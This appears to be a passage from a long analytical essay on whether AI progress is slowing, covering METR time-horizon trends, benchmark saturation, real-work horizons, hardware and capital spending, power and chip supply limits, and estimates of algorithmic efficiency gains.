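METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, from 107 to 161 days, extends about 20% either side of the central estimate. A rise in the doubling time from 4 to 4.4 months would be too small to detect within that interval. The slowdown would have to reach about 20% to fall outside it, and by then the inflection point would be eight months away. In practice, detection would take longer, because researchers cannot measure the growth rate at a single moment. They have to average over a year or more of models, which mixes the slower recent growth with faster growth from before.

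A 40-hour horizon would be 10% of a 400-hour ceiling (ten working weeks) or 1% of a 4,000-hour ceiling (about two working years). The two ceilings would affect the economy very differently, but today's doubling time would differ by about 12 days between them.

Because of this uncertainty, the absence of a slowdown in METR's data is only weak evidence that the ceiling is far away, and a slightly longer doubling time would be only weak evidence that it is near. The data can rule out ceilings that models have already passed and, with somewhat less certainty, ceilings just above the current frontier.

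### Tests that level off by themselves

Test scores can also form an S-curve while models' time horizons keep growing exponentially. For example, if a test contains only one-hour tasks and horizons double every four months from one model to the next, METR's formula with β = 1 gives the following scores.

| Months | Time horizon | Score on the test | Gain since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
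| 0 | 15 minutes | 20% | – |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 33% | 13 points |
| 8 | 1 hour | 50% | 17 points |
| 12 | 2 hours | 67% | 17 points |
| 16 | 4 hours | 80% | 13 points |
| 20 | 8 hours | 89% | 9 points |
| 24 | 16 hours | 94% | 5 points |

The scores follow an exact logistic curve with an inflection point at eight months, although capability grows exponentially throughout. The scores level off because the test has no harder questions left. In practice, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, models soon reach top scores on a new benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one, and nobody can compare the two sets of scores. Charts of these benchmarks, taken together, show one plateau after another and no long-term trend.

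METR designed the time horizon to avoid this problem, but its tasks had an upper limit too. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR wrote that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. The larger January 2026 collection contained 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, so the data put almost no upper bound on its ability. The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Lee reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and concludes that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical accident.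 When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

When a test runs out of hard tasks, a horizon chart may become erratic instead of flattening. If a model fails only a few tasks, a change in one or two results can raise or lower its estimated horizon by many hours, so a sudden jump on the chart is as suspect as a sudden plateau.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

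Epoch AI's index deals with saturation differently, by combining many benchmarks of varying difficulty. Models scored on several benchmarks link the easy tests to the harder ones, so the index can still rank a model that gets nearly everything right on an easy test above others if it does better on a hard one.

Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The faster rate has held up since. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's data, Epoch AI now puts the increase at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

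Anthropic's internal version shows a much larger change. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that scores on this version have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is the main public evidence for METR's claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. An earlier estimate, which excluded the newest internal models, was about 1.7.

None of these series is bending downwards. If the index rises 15 points a year and the time horizon doubles every four months, each doubling is worth about five points. If time horizons followed a logistic curve, the index's growth would then slow from 15 points a year to 13.5 at 10% of the ceiling and to 7.5 at the inflection point. The index is growing by 14 to 16 points a year, so AI is unlikely to be near the inflection point of such a curve. But a ceiling ten times higher than the present frontier would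 be harder to detect, because it would slow growth by only 1.5 points a year, which is less than the difference between the estimates from Epoch AI and OpenAI.

The straight line proves little, because its shape depends on the scale Epoch AI chose. The change of pace in 2024 is more informative. METR's data show a change at about the same time, and the growth rate of time horizons would not rise if they followed a single S-curve.

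### Horizons on real work

Test results can also rise faster than usefulness. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to show how much real work AI can do. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes or limit resources. He also objects that METR compared models with a very small and unrepresentative group of people. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop considerably when people, rather than a program, judge the work as a whole.

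*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to compare models' time horizons on benchmarks with their horizons on real work, both at an 80% success rate. Naam estimates the benchmark horizons by converting models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR horizons. For the same models, these are 33 times as long as the horizons for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

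Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which works out to about 9 minutes. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for longer research tasks, which allow a rough check. The last two rows below come from fitting METR's formula to the two success rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

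| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon in October is close to Naam's figure and has barely changed since March. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. OpenAI's data therefore support Naam's claim that AI is much less reliable on real work, but they show slow growth only at the 80% success rate.

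The 80% figures are also less certain, because they extend the formula from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Some real tasks may fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information or an idea that cannot work. If a fifth of all tasks failed for such reasons, no model could reach 80% at any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate the true improvement.

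A working week is about 18 times as long as OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. If that ratio stayed constant, capability on real work would grow at the same exponential rate as test results, about four doublings, or 15 to 17 months, behind them. If the ratio keeps growing, capability on real work is increasing more slowly than the test results on METR's chart, and it could reach its inflection point while those results are still climbing.

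The gap also differs greatly between kinds of work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that required code for running models efficiently. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

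## How long hardware growth can last

Capability scores cannot show where a distant ceiling is, but hardware depends on money, electricity, memory and factories, and there are records of all four. Published growth rates for "AI compute" are hard to compare because they describe different quantities: the world's stock of AI chips, the chips sold each quarter, the largest data centre and the largest training run. Researchers usually state the first three in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total computing power.

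| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of AI chips | about 3x | 2025 | about 20 million H100-equivalents |
| New chips sold | 2.5x | since 2024 | 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Largest data centre | 3.3x | since August 2024 | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
| Largest training runs | 5x | since 2020 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest known |

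All four rates come from Epoch AI's work, and none of them can stand in for another.

### Stock and sales

In January 2026, Epoch AI wrote that total computing capacity from AI chips had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. In October, it reported that new capacity had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Both figures describe sales. The heading of the January analysis refers to total capacity, but Epoch AI fitted the trend to the computing power sold each quarter. The two rates differ mainly because the January period includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

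Sums from the January data show the surge and the period after it. The estimates start in late 2022 for Google and in 2024 for several other makers, so the last column compares only makers with data for both years.

| Third quarter of | H100-equivalents sold | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | – |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 4.6x |
| 2024 | 1.36 million | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9x |

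Growth in the stock follows growth in sales with a lag. Epoch AI estimated in May that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock grows 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, and then settles at 2.5-fold a year.

This pace is not slow by longer-term standards. In an older Epoch AI data series, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, so 2023 looks like the exception.

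Epoch AI also saw signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. Buyers may have been between chip generations, since Nvidia recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. Two later items in Epoch AI's *AI chips* count against a sharp slowdown. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, and total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year on a measure that includes memory and communication between chips, so H100-equivalents may understate how much useful work the new hardware can do.

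### The largest sites and the largest runs

The record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found somewhat slower growth for leading systems in earlier data, with a doubling every nine months. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee now holds the record, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The biggest project on Epoch AI's list, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The largest site's capacity would then have grown about 2.2 times a year from November 2026, well below the recent rate of 3.3. Another company could still build a larger site by then. SpaceX, for example, built Colossus 1 in 122 days and plans to spend far more on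 its Tennessee sites in 2027.

Training runs have grown faster than any of these. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November, puts the growth in their computing power at 5 times a year since 2020 and the growth in their cost at 3.5 times. The two rates are consistent, since 3.5 times the spending at 1.49 times the computing power per dollar gives 5.2 times the computing power. However, there is little data on the recent part of the trend, and the largest run of known size is still that of xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025.

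If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 5-fold a year and sales of new computing power grow 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of new computing power doubles every year. Developers have made their runs grow faster than sales by training for longer and by acquiring chips faster than everyone else. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later.

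The leading developers can outpace the industry only until they use most of the world's AI chips, which could take about four years at recent rates. After that, their compute could keep growing 4-fold a year only if the whole industry's compute grew as fast, which would require annual spending to rise about 2.8-fold each year. Epoch AI's May analysis suggests spending of $1 trillion in 2027, which would reach $7.6 trillion in 2029 at that rate.

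### An earlier slowdown, and a forecast of one

Growth in training compute has slowed before. The 300,000-fold increase that Hernandez and Brown used is about 8 times a year over the six years to 2018, or about 12 times a year if the period ends in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that held the record for training compute. The rate since 2020 has been about half of that.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, forecast in 2022 that growth would slow, and thought the slowdown might already have begun. It expected this because training was expensive, the supply of AI chips was limited, and very large models congested the flow of data between processors. CSET was almost certain that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the previous decade's growth.

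The figures available in 2022 supported the claim that a slowdown had begun. CSET wrote that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that popularised deep learning. That is only double the 300,000-fold increase developers had reached by 2018. If compute had kept growing 10 times a year after 2020, the largest training runs would now be about 500,000 times bigger than in 2020. On Epoch AI's trend, they would be about 10,000 times bigger.

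But CSET did not foresee the recovery. The 600,000-fold increase from 2012 to 2020 averages 5.3 times a year, and Epoch AI estimates growth of 5 times a year since then, so developers have roughly kept up the earlier rate. They paid the higher costs, chip makers expanded production, and engineers learned to train on hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

CSET also expected researchers to turn from brute force to methods designed for particular applications, as DeepMind had done with AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures. Instead, most of the money went into larger general-purpose models. CSET identified real obstacles but underestimated how much companies would pay to overcome them.

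### Where a factor of 2.5 comes from

The growth in new computing power is roughly the growth in spending times the growth in what a dollar buys. For spending, the best public figures come from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the four companies' October guidance for 2026 and gets $720–740 billion. At $725 billion, their capital spending would be 77% higher than in 2025. The rest is arithmetic:

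1.77 × 1.4 = 2.5

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for a little over 60% of the growth. The result matches Epoch AI's rate for new chips, but this is partly luck, because capital spending also covers buildings, power equipment and warehouses, and other companies buy AI chips too.

The factor of 1.4 is also an average of slow and fast periods. Epoch AI found that the computing power a dollar buys in new AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023 after inflation, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Because spending is measured in current dollars, the right rate to compare it with is the one without the inflation adjustment, which is 45% and raises the product to 2.6. But price-performance improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With spending up 77%, computing power would grow 1.9-fold in a year at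 the slower rate and 3.5-fold at the faster one. A few slow quarters before a new chip generation are therefore weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

### Extending the spending trend to 2030

If the four companies raised their spending by 77% every year, they would spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028, $4 trillion in 2029 and $7.1 trillion in 2030. The table compares this with slower growth. It assumes that world output is about $120 trillion in 2026 and grows 5% a year in current dollars, and that price-performance keeps improving 1.45-fold.

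| Growth in spending per year | Spending in 2030 | Share of world output | Growth in new computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% | 2.6x |
| 40% | $2.8 trillion | 1.9% | 2.0x |
| 10% | $1.1 trillion | 0.7% | 1.6x |
| 0% | $0.7 trillion | 0.5% | 1.45x |

Spending 4.9% of world output is possible, but it would be a huge change. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that all US investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of the country's output in early 2026, after a doubling that made it a leading source of growth in private investment. On the 77% path, four companies would be spending 23% of world output by 2033, close to the share the world now invests in all housing, roads, factories and machines. The trend must break before then unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

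In most forecasts, growth slows sooner. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. That is at most about 60% more than the four companies' 2026 total, and the increase is smaller if the bank's figure covers more than those four.

### Finance and revenue

Until recently the four companies paid for their data centres largely out of profits. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times. Over the same year the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36 billion to minus $45 billion. Only Microsoft's remained positive. Investors reacted by selling, and the four companies lost almost $900 billion in combined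 market value.

A growing share of the money comes from lenders. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. Amazon still intends to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than this year's $220 billion, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, says in Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*.

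AI developers have much less profit to borrow against than these companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got around this. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected part, which is repaid last. Five data-centre projects raised another $15.2 billion in a similar way, with Google backing the rent.

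Anthropic announced this programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and much of the money was in place before revenue rose sharply in 2026. Epoch AI therefore thinks finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but Anthropic's example is weaker evidence about later growth, because the total of nearly $50 billion is only about 7% of what the four large companies will spend in 2026.

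Suppliers' guarantees also add a risk, because if demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose chip sales just as lenders called on its guarantees. These guarantees are getting larger. The Signal (2026), a daily newsletter, reports that Nvidia will guarantee about $105 billion of OpenAI's rent and power payments at an 8-gigawatt site in Ohio.

The Information reports that the industry is less confident and sees capital as having become the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. McKinsey projects 156 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030, which could bring total investment close to $7 trillion. On the 77% path, the four companies would spend that much in 2030 alone, and more than $15 trillion between 2026 and 2030.

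### Power

The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of electricity, including power for cooling, networking and the rest of the data centre, according to Epoch AI. That total is 2.5 times the chips' own rated power.

More efficient chips partly offset the growth in demand for power. The record for computing power at one site doubles every seven months, while the record for electrical power doubles every ten. Computing power per watt at the largest sites has therefore improved about 1.4-fold a year. If that continues and the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, its power needs will grow about 1.75-fold a year, from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 490 gigawatts at the end of 2030, which is roughly the average electricity use of the United States.

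McKinsey's projected 156 gigawatts would allow much less growth. Even if AI used all of it, electrical power for AI would grow only 1.4-fold a year from its 2025 level, and computing power about 2-fold a year. McKinsey was projecting demand, though, so suppliers might be able to deliver more.

A shortage of electricity is more likely to delay growth than to stop it, since companies can build gas turbines, solar farms and batteries if they pay enough and wait. Delays are already affecting spending. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity.

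### Memory, packaging and chip factories

An AI processor consists of logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the data. Manufacturers join them in a step called advanced packaging. Because every processor needs all three, the scarcest one limits how many processors can be made. Epoch AI identified memory and packaging, rather than logic dies, as the bottlenecks of 2025.

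Memory makers can convert production of ordinary memory to HBM, just as logic production can shift to AI from other products. This leaves less memory for phones and computers, and the fast growth ends when little production is left to convert.

According to readers of Nesov's essay, AI used 5–10% of advanced logic chip production in 2025, and computing power per unit of chip area grows 1.35-fold a year. To sell 2.5 times as much AI computing power each year, chip makers would therefore need 1.85 times as much area. If total production grows 20% a year, in line with the growth in chip-printing machines that Wiblin cited, AI's share would grow 1.54-fold a year and reach 100% roughly between 2030 and 2032. Growth would have to slow earlier, because phones, laptops and ordinary servers would still need some of those chips.

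Chip makers could avoid this by building more factories, but they have to decide years ahead. New equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a new factory takes four to five years, including permits. A factory ordered at the end of 2026 would start adding supply around 2031. Manufacturers also remember earlier gluts, so they may hesitate to build for demand that could disappear. Buyers are already competing for the existing supply. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in 2026.

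### The argument from lead times

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made a general argument from these delays. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to expand about tenfold at a time and check the returns before expanding again. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that can't be bought ready-made.

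| A developer's spending on compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | An upgraded chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

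Each tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to around 2035 and reduce average growth over the decade to about 1.5-fold a year.

The five-year delay depends on how the lead times add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so one extra year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. Edelman and Ho get a longer delay because they assume that delays accumulate from one project to the next. This makes sense if investors wait for each project's results before ordering the next data centre. If investors order it while the last one is still under construction, much of the delay disappears. Edelman and Ho also say the effect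 could be half as large as they estimate.

Gigawatt-scale data centres take 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's 2026 dashboard data, which is within the range in the table. But investors have not waited. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. On the 2.2-fold trend, it would have spent about $37 billion. Anthropic's lenders committed money before the data centres existed, and the headline of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* suggests that the company now orders compute far ahead.

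So leading developers' budgets have not yet shown the slowdown that Edelman and Ho expected "soon". Their argument may still hold for the next tenfold increase. OpenAI can spend $50 billion a year by relying on existing chip factories and on capacity taken from other products, but spending $500 billion a year would require new factories, and someone would have to start building them before the revenue to pay for them exists. Edelman and Ho also said that training runs could keep growing 5-fold for another year or two after growth in a lab's total compute slowed, if the lab used a larger fraction of its chips for training.

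### Whether scaling can continue to 2030

Epoch AI has also published the main case for continued growth. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined power, chips, data and communication delays between chips, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. According to the dashboard, the trends in training compute, cost and data-centre size still "appear set to continue through 2030".

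The 2024 study supports a very large further increase in training compute, but it does not show that the present rate can last. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, developers could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 if training compute tripled each year. At the dashboard's rate of 5 times a year, they would reach about 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP, nearly 20 times more. In its own May analysis, Epoch AI calls the scaling of compute unsustainable unless the world changes fundamentally soon.

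Going by Nesov's figures, the smaller target would require a system equal to about 60 million H100s. This assumes a run four times larger than the one he projected for 2028, completed in the same time, about three months. If growth in sales of new computing power slows to 1.6-fold a year after 2026, the world's stock would still reach about 330 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The run would use 18% of that stock, slightly more than OpenAI's share of the world's chips at the end of 2025.

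Enough electricity would be harder to find in one place. If chips' energy efficiency keeps improving at the present rate, 60 million H100-equivalents would draw about 21 gigawatts in 2029, more than twice as much as the planned Ohio site. The developer could connect several sites or train for longer. A nine-month run, the longest that Epoch AI considers economic, would need a third of the chips and about 7 gigawatts.

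The money also looks attainable. Nesov's 2028 system costs $140 billion, so one four times faster would cost about $290 billion in 2030 if price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year. SpaceX plans to spend almost that much, $278 billion, on its Tennessee data centres in 2027 alone, according to Finance.ua.

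## Where the algorithmic efficiency gains come from

Analysts can count chips and add up budgets, but algorithmic efficiency has no unit of its own, so they have to infer it from the progress that growing compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the economic growth left over after accounting for capital and labour. Estimates made this way also include the effects of anything that researchers overlook or measure badly.

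### Two ways to measure efficiency

The simpler method tracks the least compute needed to reach a fixed score. Hernandez and Brown used it for their AlexNet comparison, where the 44-fold saving works out to an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. The method needs few assumptions, but the result depends on which score is chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach different levels of accuracy fell on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. The last column converts its halving times to yearly rates.

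| Accuracy | Time for the required compute to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9x |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0x |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5x |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.7 months | about 250,000x |

The last rate is not credible, because only the best models of the time came close to 88%, so there was very little history from which to calculate a trend.

The other method fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. A simple version is

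capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need e^(Δb/k) times less compute to reach the same capability.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, applied a more detailed model of this kind to language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 models, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The estimate has been influential, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

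*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with newer models. It put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To estimate k, it compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because models of the same generation share their algorithms and data.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Gain per year | 95% interval |
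|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 2–10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1–10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7–50x |

Using the average k, Ho and his co-authors estimated a gain of about 6 times a year. LLaMA 3.1 gives a much higher figure because its capability rose less with compute, so algorithms and data account for more of the overall progress in the formula. They distrusted this result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Four models can therefore change the estimate several-fold.

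MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) returned to measuring the compute needed to reach fixed scores. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on a general index, the analysis fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached the score with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on an average that used subjective weights.

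The table puts these estimates beside the rough guess of tenfold a year that Ho published through Epoch AI in 2026.

| What the estimate covers | Method | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Fixed score | 1.7x | not given |
| Image recognition, up to 2022 | Statistical model | 2.5x | 1.4–8x |
| Language model pretraining, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 2.7x | 1.8–6.3x |
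| Language models, up to 2025 | Statistical model | 6x | 1–50x |
| Same data, as a check | Fixed scores | 10x | 2–400x |
| Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | Fixed scores | 16x or 60x | not given |
| MIRI's forecast for catching up | Judgement | 20x | 2–200x |
| All stages of training, 2026 | Judgement | 10x | 2–50x |

Even these intervals may be too narrow. With updated data, the interval for the 2012–2023 estimate widens to 1.5–64x, according to Epoch AI.

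### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI estimated how quickly other developers can match a capability once someone has reached it. Those developers have an advantage the pioneer lacked, because they can use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and developers don't learn from distillation how to build a better teacher. They could therefore catch up quickly even if gains at the frontier were much slower.

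The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, while later estimates include some models with reasoning training. Epoch AI equates reasoning training to roughly a tenfold increase in compute on some benchmarks.

The data are also thin, which affects fixed-score estimates most. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about five times less training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. The comparison mainly shows that two companies used very different amounts of compute to train similar models.

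Statistical models have trouble with such differences too. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how this assumption can bias the estimate. Suppose a developer with poor methods makes up for them with ten times as much data as a rival, and the two models score the same. A statistical model that ignores the difference in methods will estimate that extra data has almost no effect, and so attribute too much of the improvement from year to year to algorithms. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low.

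Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed avoid this problem. Compared with their results, the 2024 study's value of about 0.04 for the benefit of extra data looks far too low. Whitfill initially estimates that the study overstated the growth rate of efficiency about ninefold. If so, the halving time would be over six years instead of 8.4 months, and the yearly gain would be 1.1 times instead of 2.7 times. Ho calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". But it depends on a single comparison, and the study could instead have understated progress.

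Developers' methods seem to differ a great deal. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that some developers need up to 61 times more compute than others to reach the same capability. Improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold.

Still, several methods suggest that algorithmic efficiency grows by at least a few times each year. One of OpenAI's small open models, gpt-oss-20b, was trained with about the same compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from that result that efficiency has grown by 2 to 5 times a year.

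### Replacing new components with old ones

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two designs are so similar. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace such gains to particular inventions. They began with the 2024 study's finding, which amounts to a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023.

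The researchers mainly used ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They trained small Transformers with one modern component at a time replaced by an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting a network's values), the method for keeping the network's internal numbers in a stable range, and the method for encoding word order. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training, made almost no difference.

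The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times more efficient than the team's older baseline design, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. One reason may be that developers choose components that work well together, so replacing one lowers efficiency by more than its share of the total gain. Multiplying published gains from separate papers is likely to overestimate progress in the same way.

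The team then included estimates from other work: a factor of 2 for sparse models, up to 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Combined with the earlier gains, these multiply to about 76, and the 22,000 is about 290 times larger.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and his co-authors think scale-dependence fills most of this gap. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and was a standard design until Transformers replaced it in 2017 and 2018. They trained both at a range of sizes and measured the compute each needed to reach the same loss. No model can predict text perfectly, so they first subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the unavoidable loss, from every result. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times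 less to reach 2.5, a harder target.

The fitted curves show why the advantage grows. If C is training compute, the remaining loss is

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(-0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(-0.093)

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute rises. At equal loss, its compute advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 - 1), or C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's own compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. An early Transformer without the later components had an exponent of -0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so those components save a similar factor of compute at every scale.

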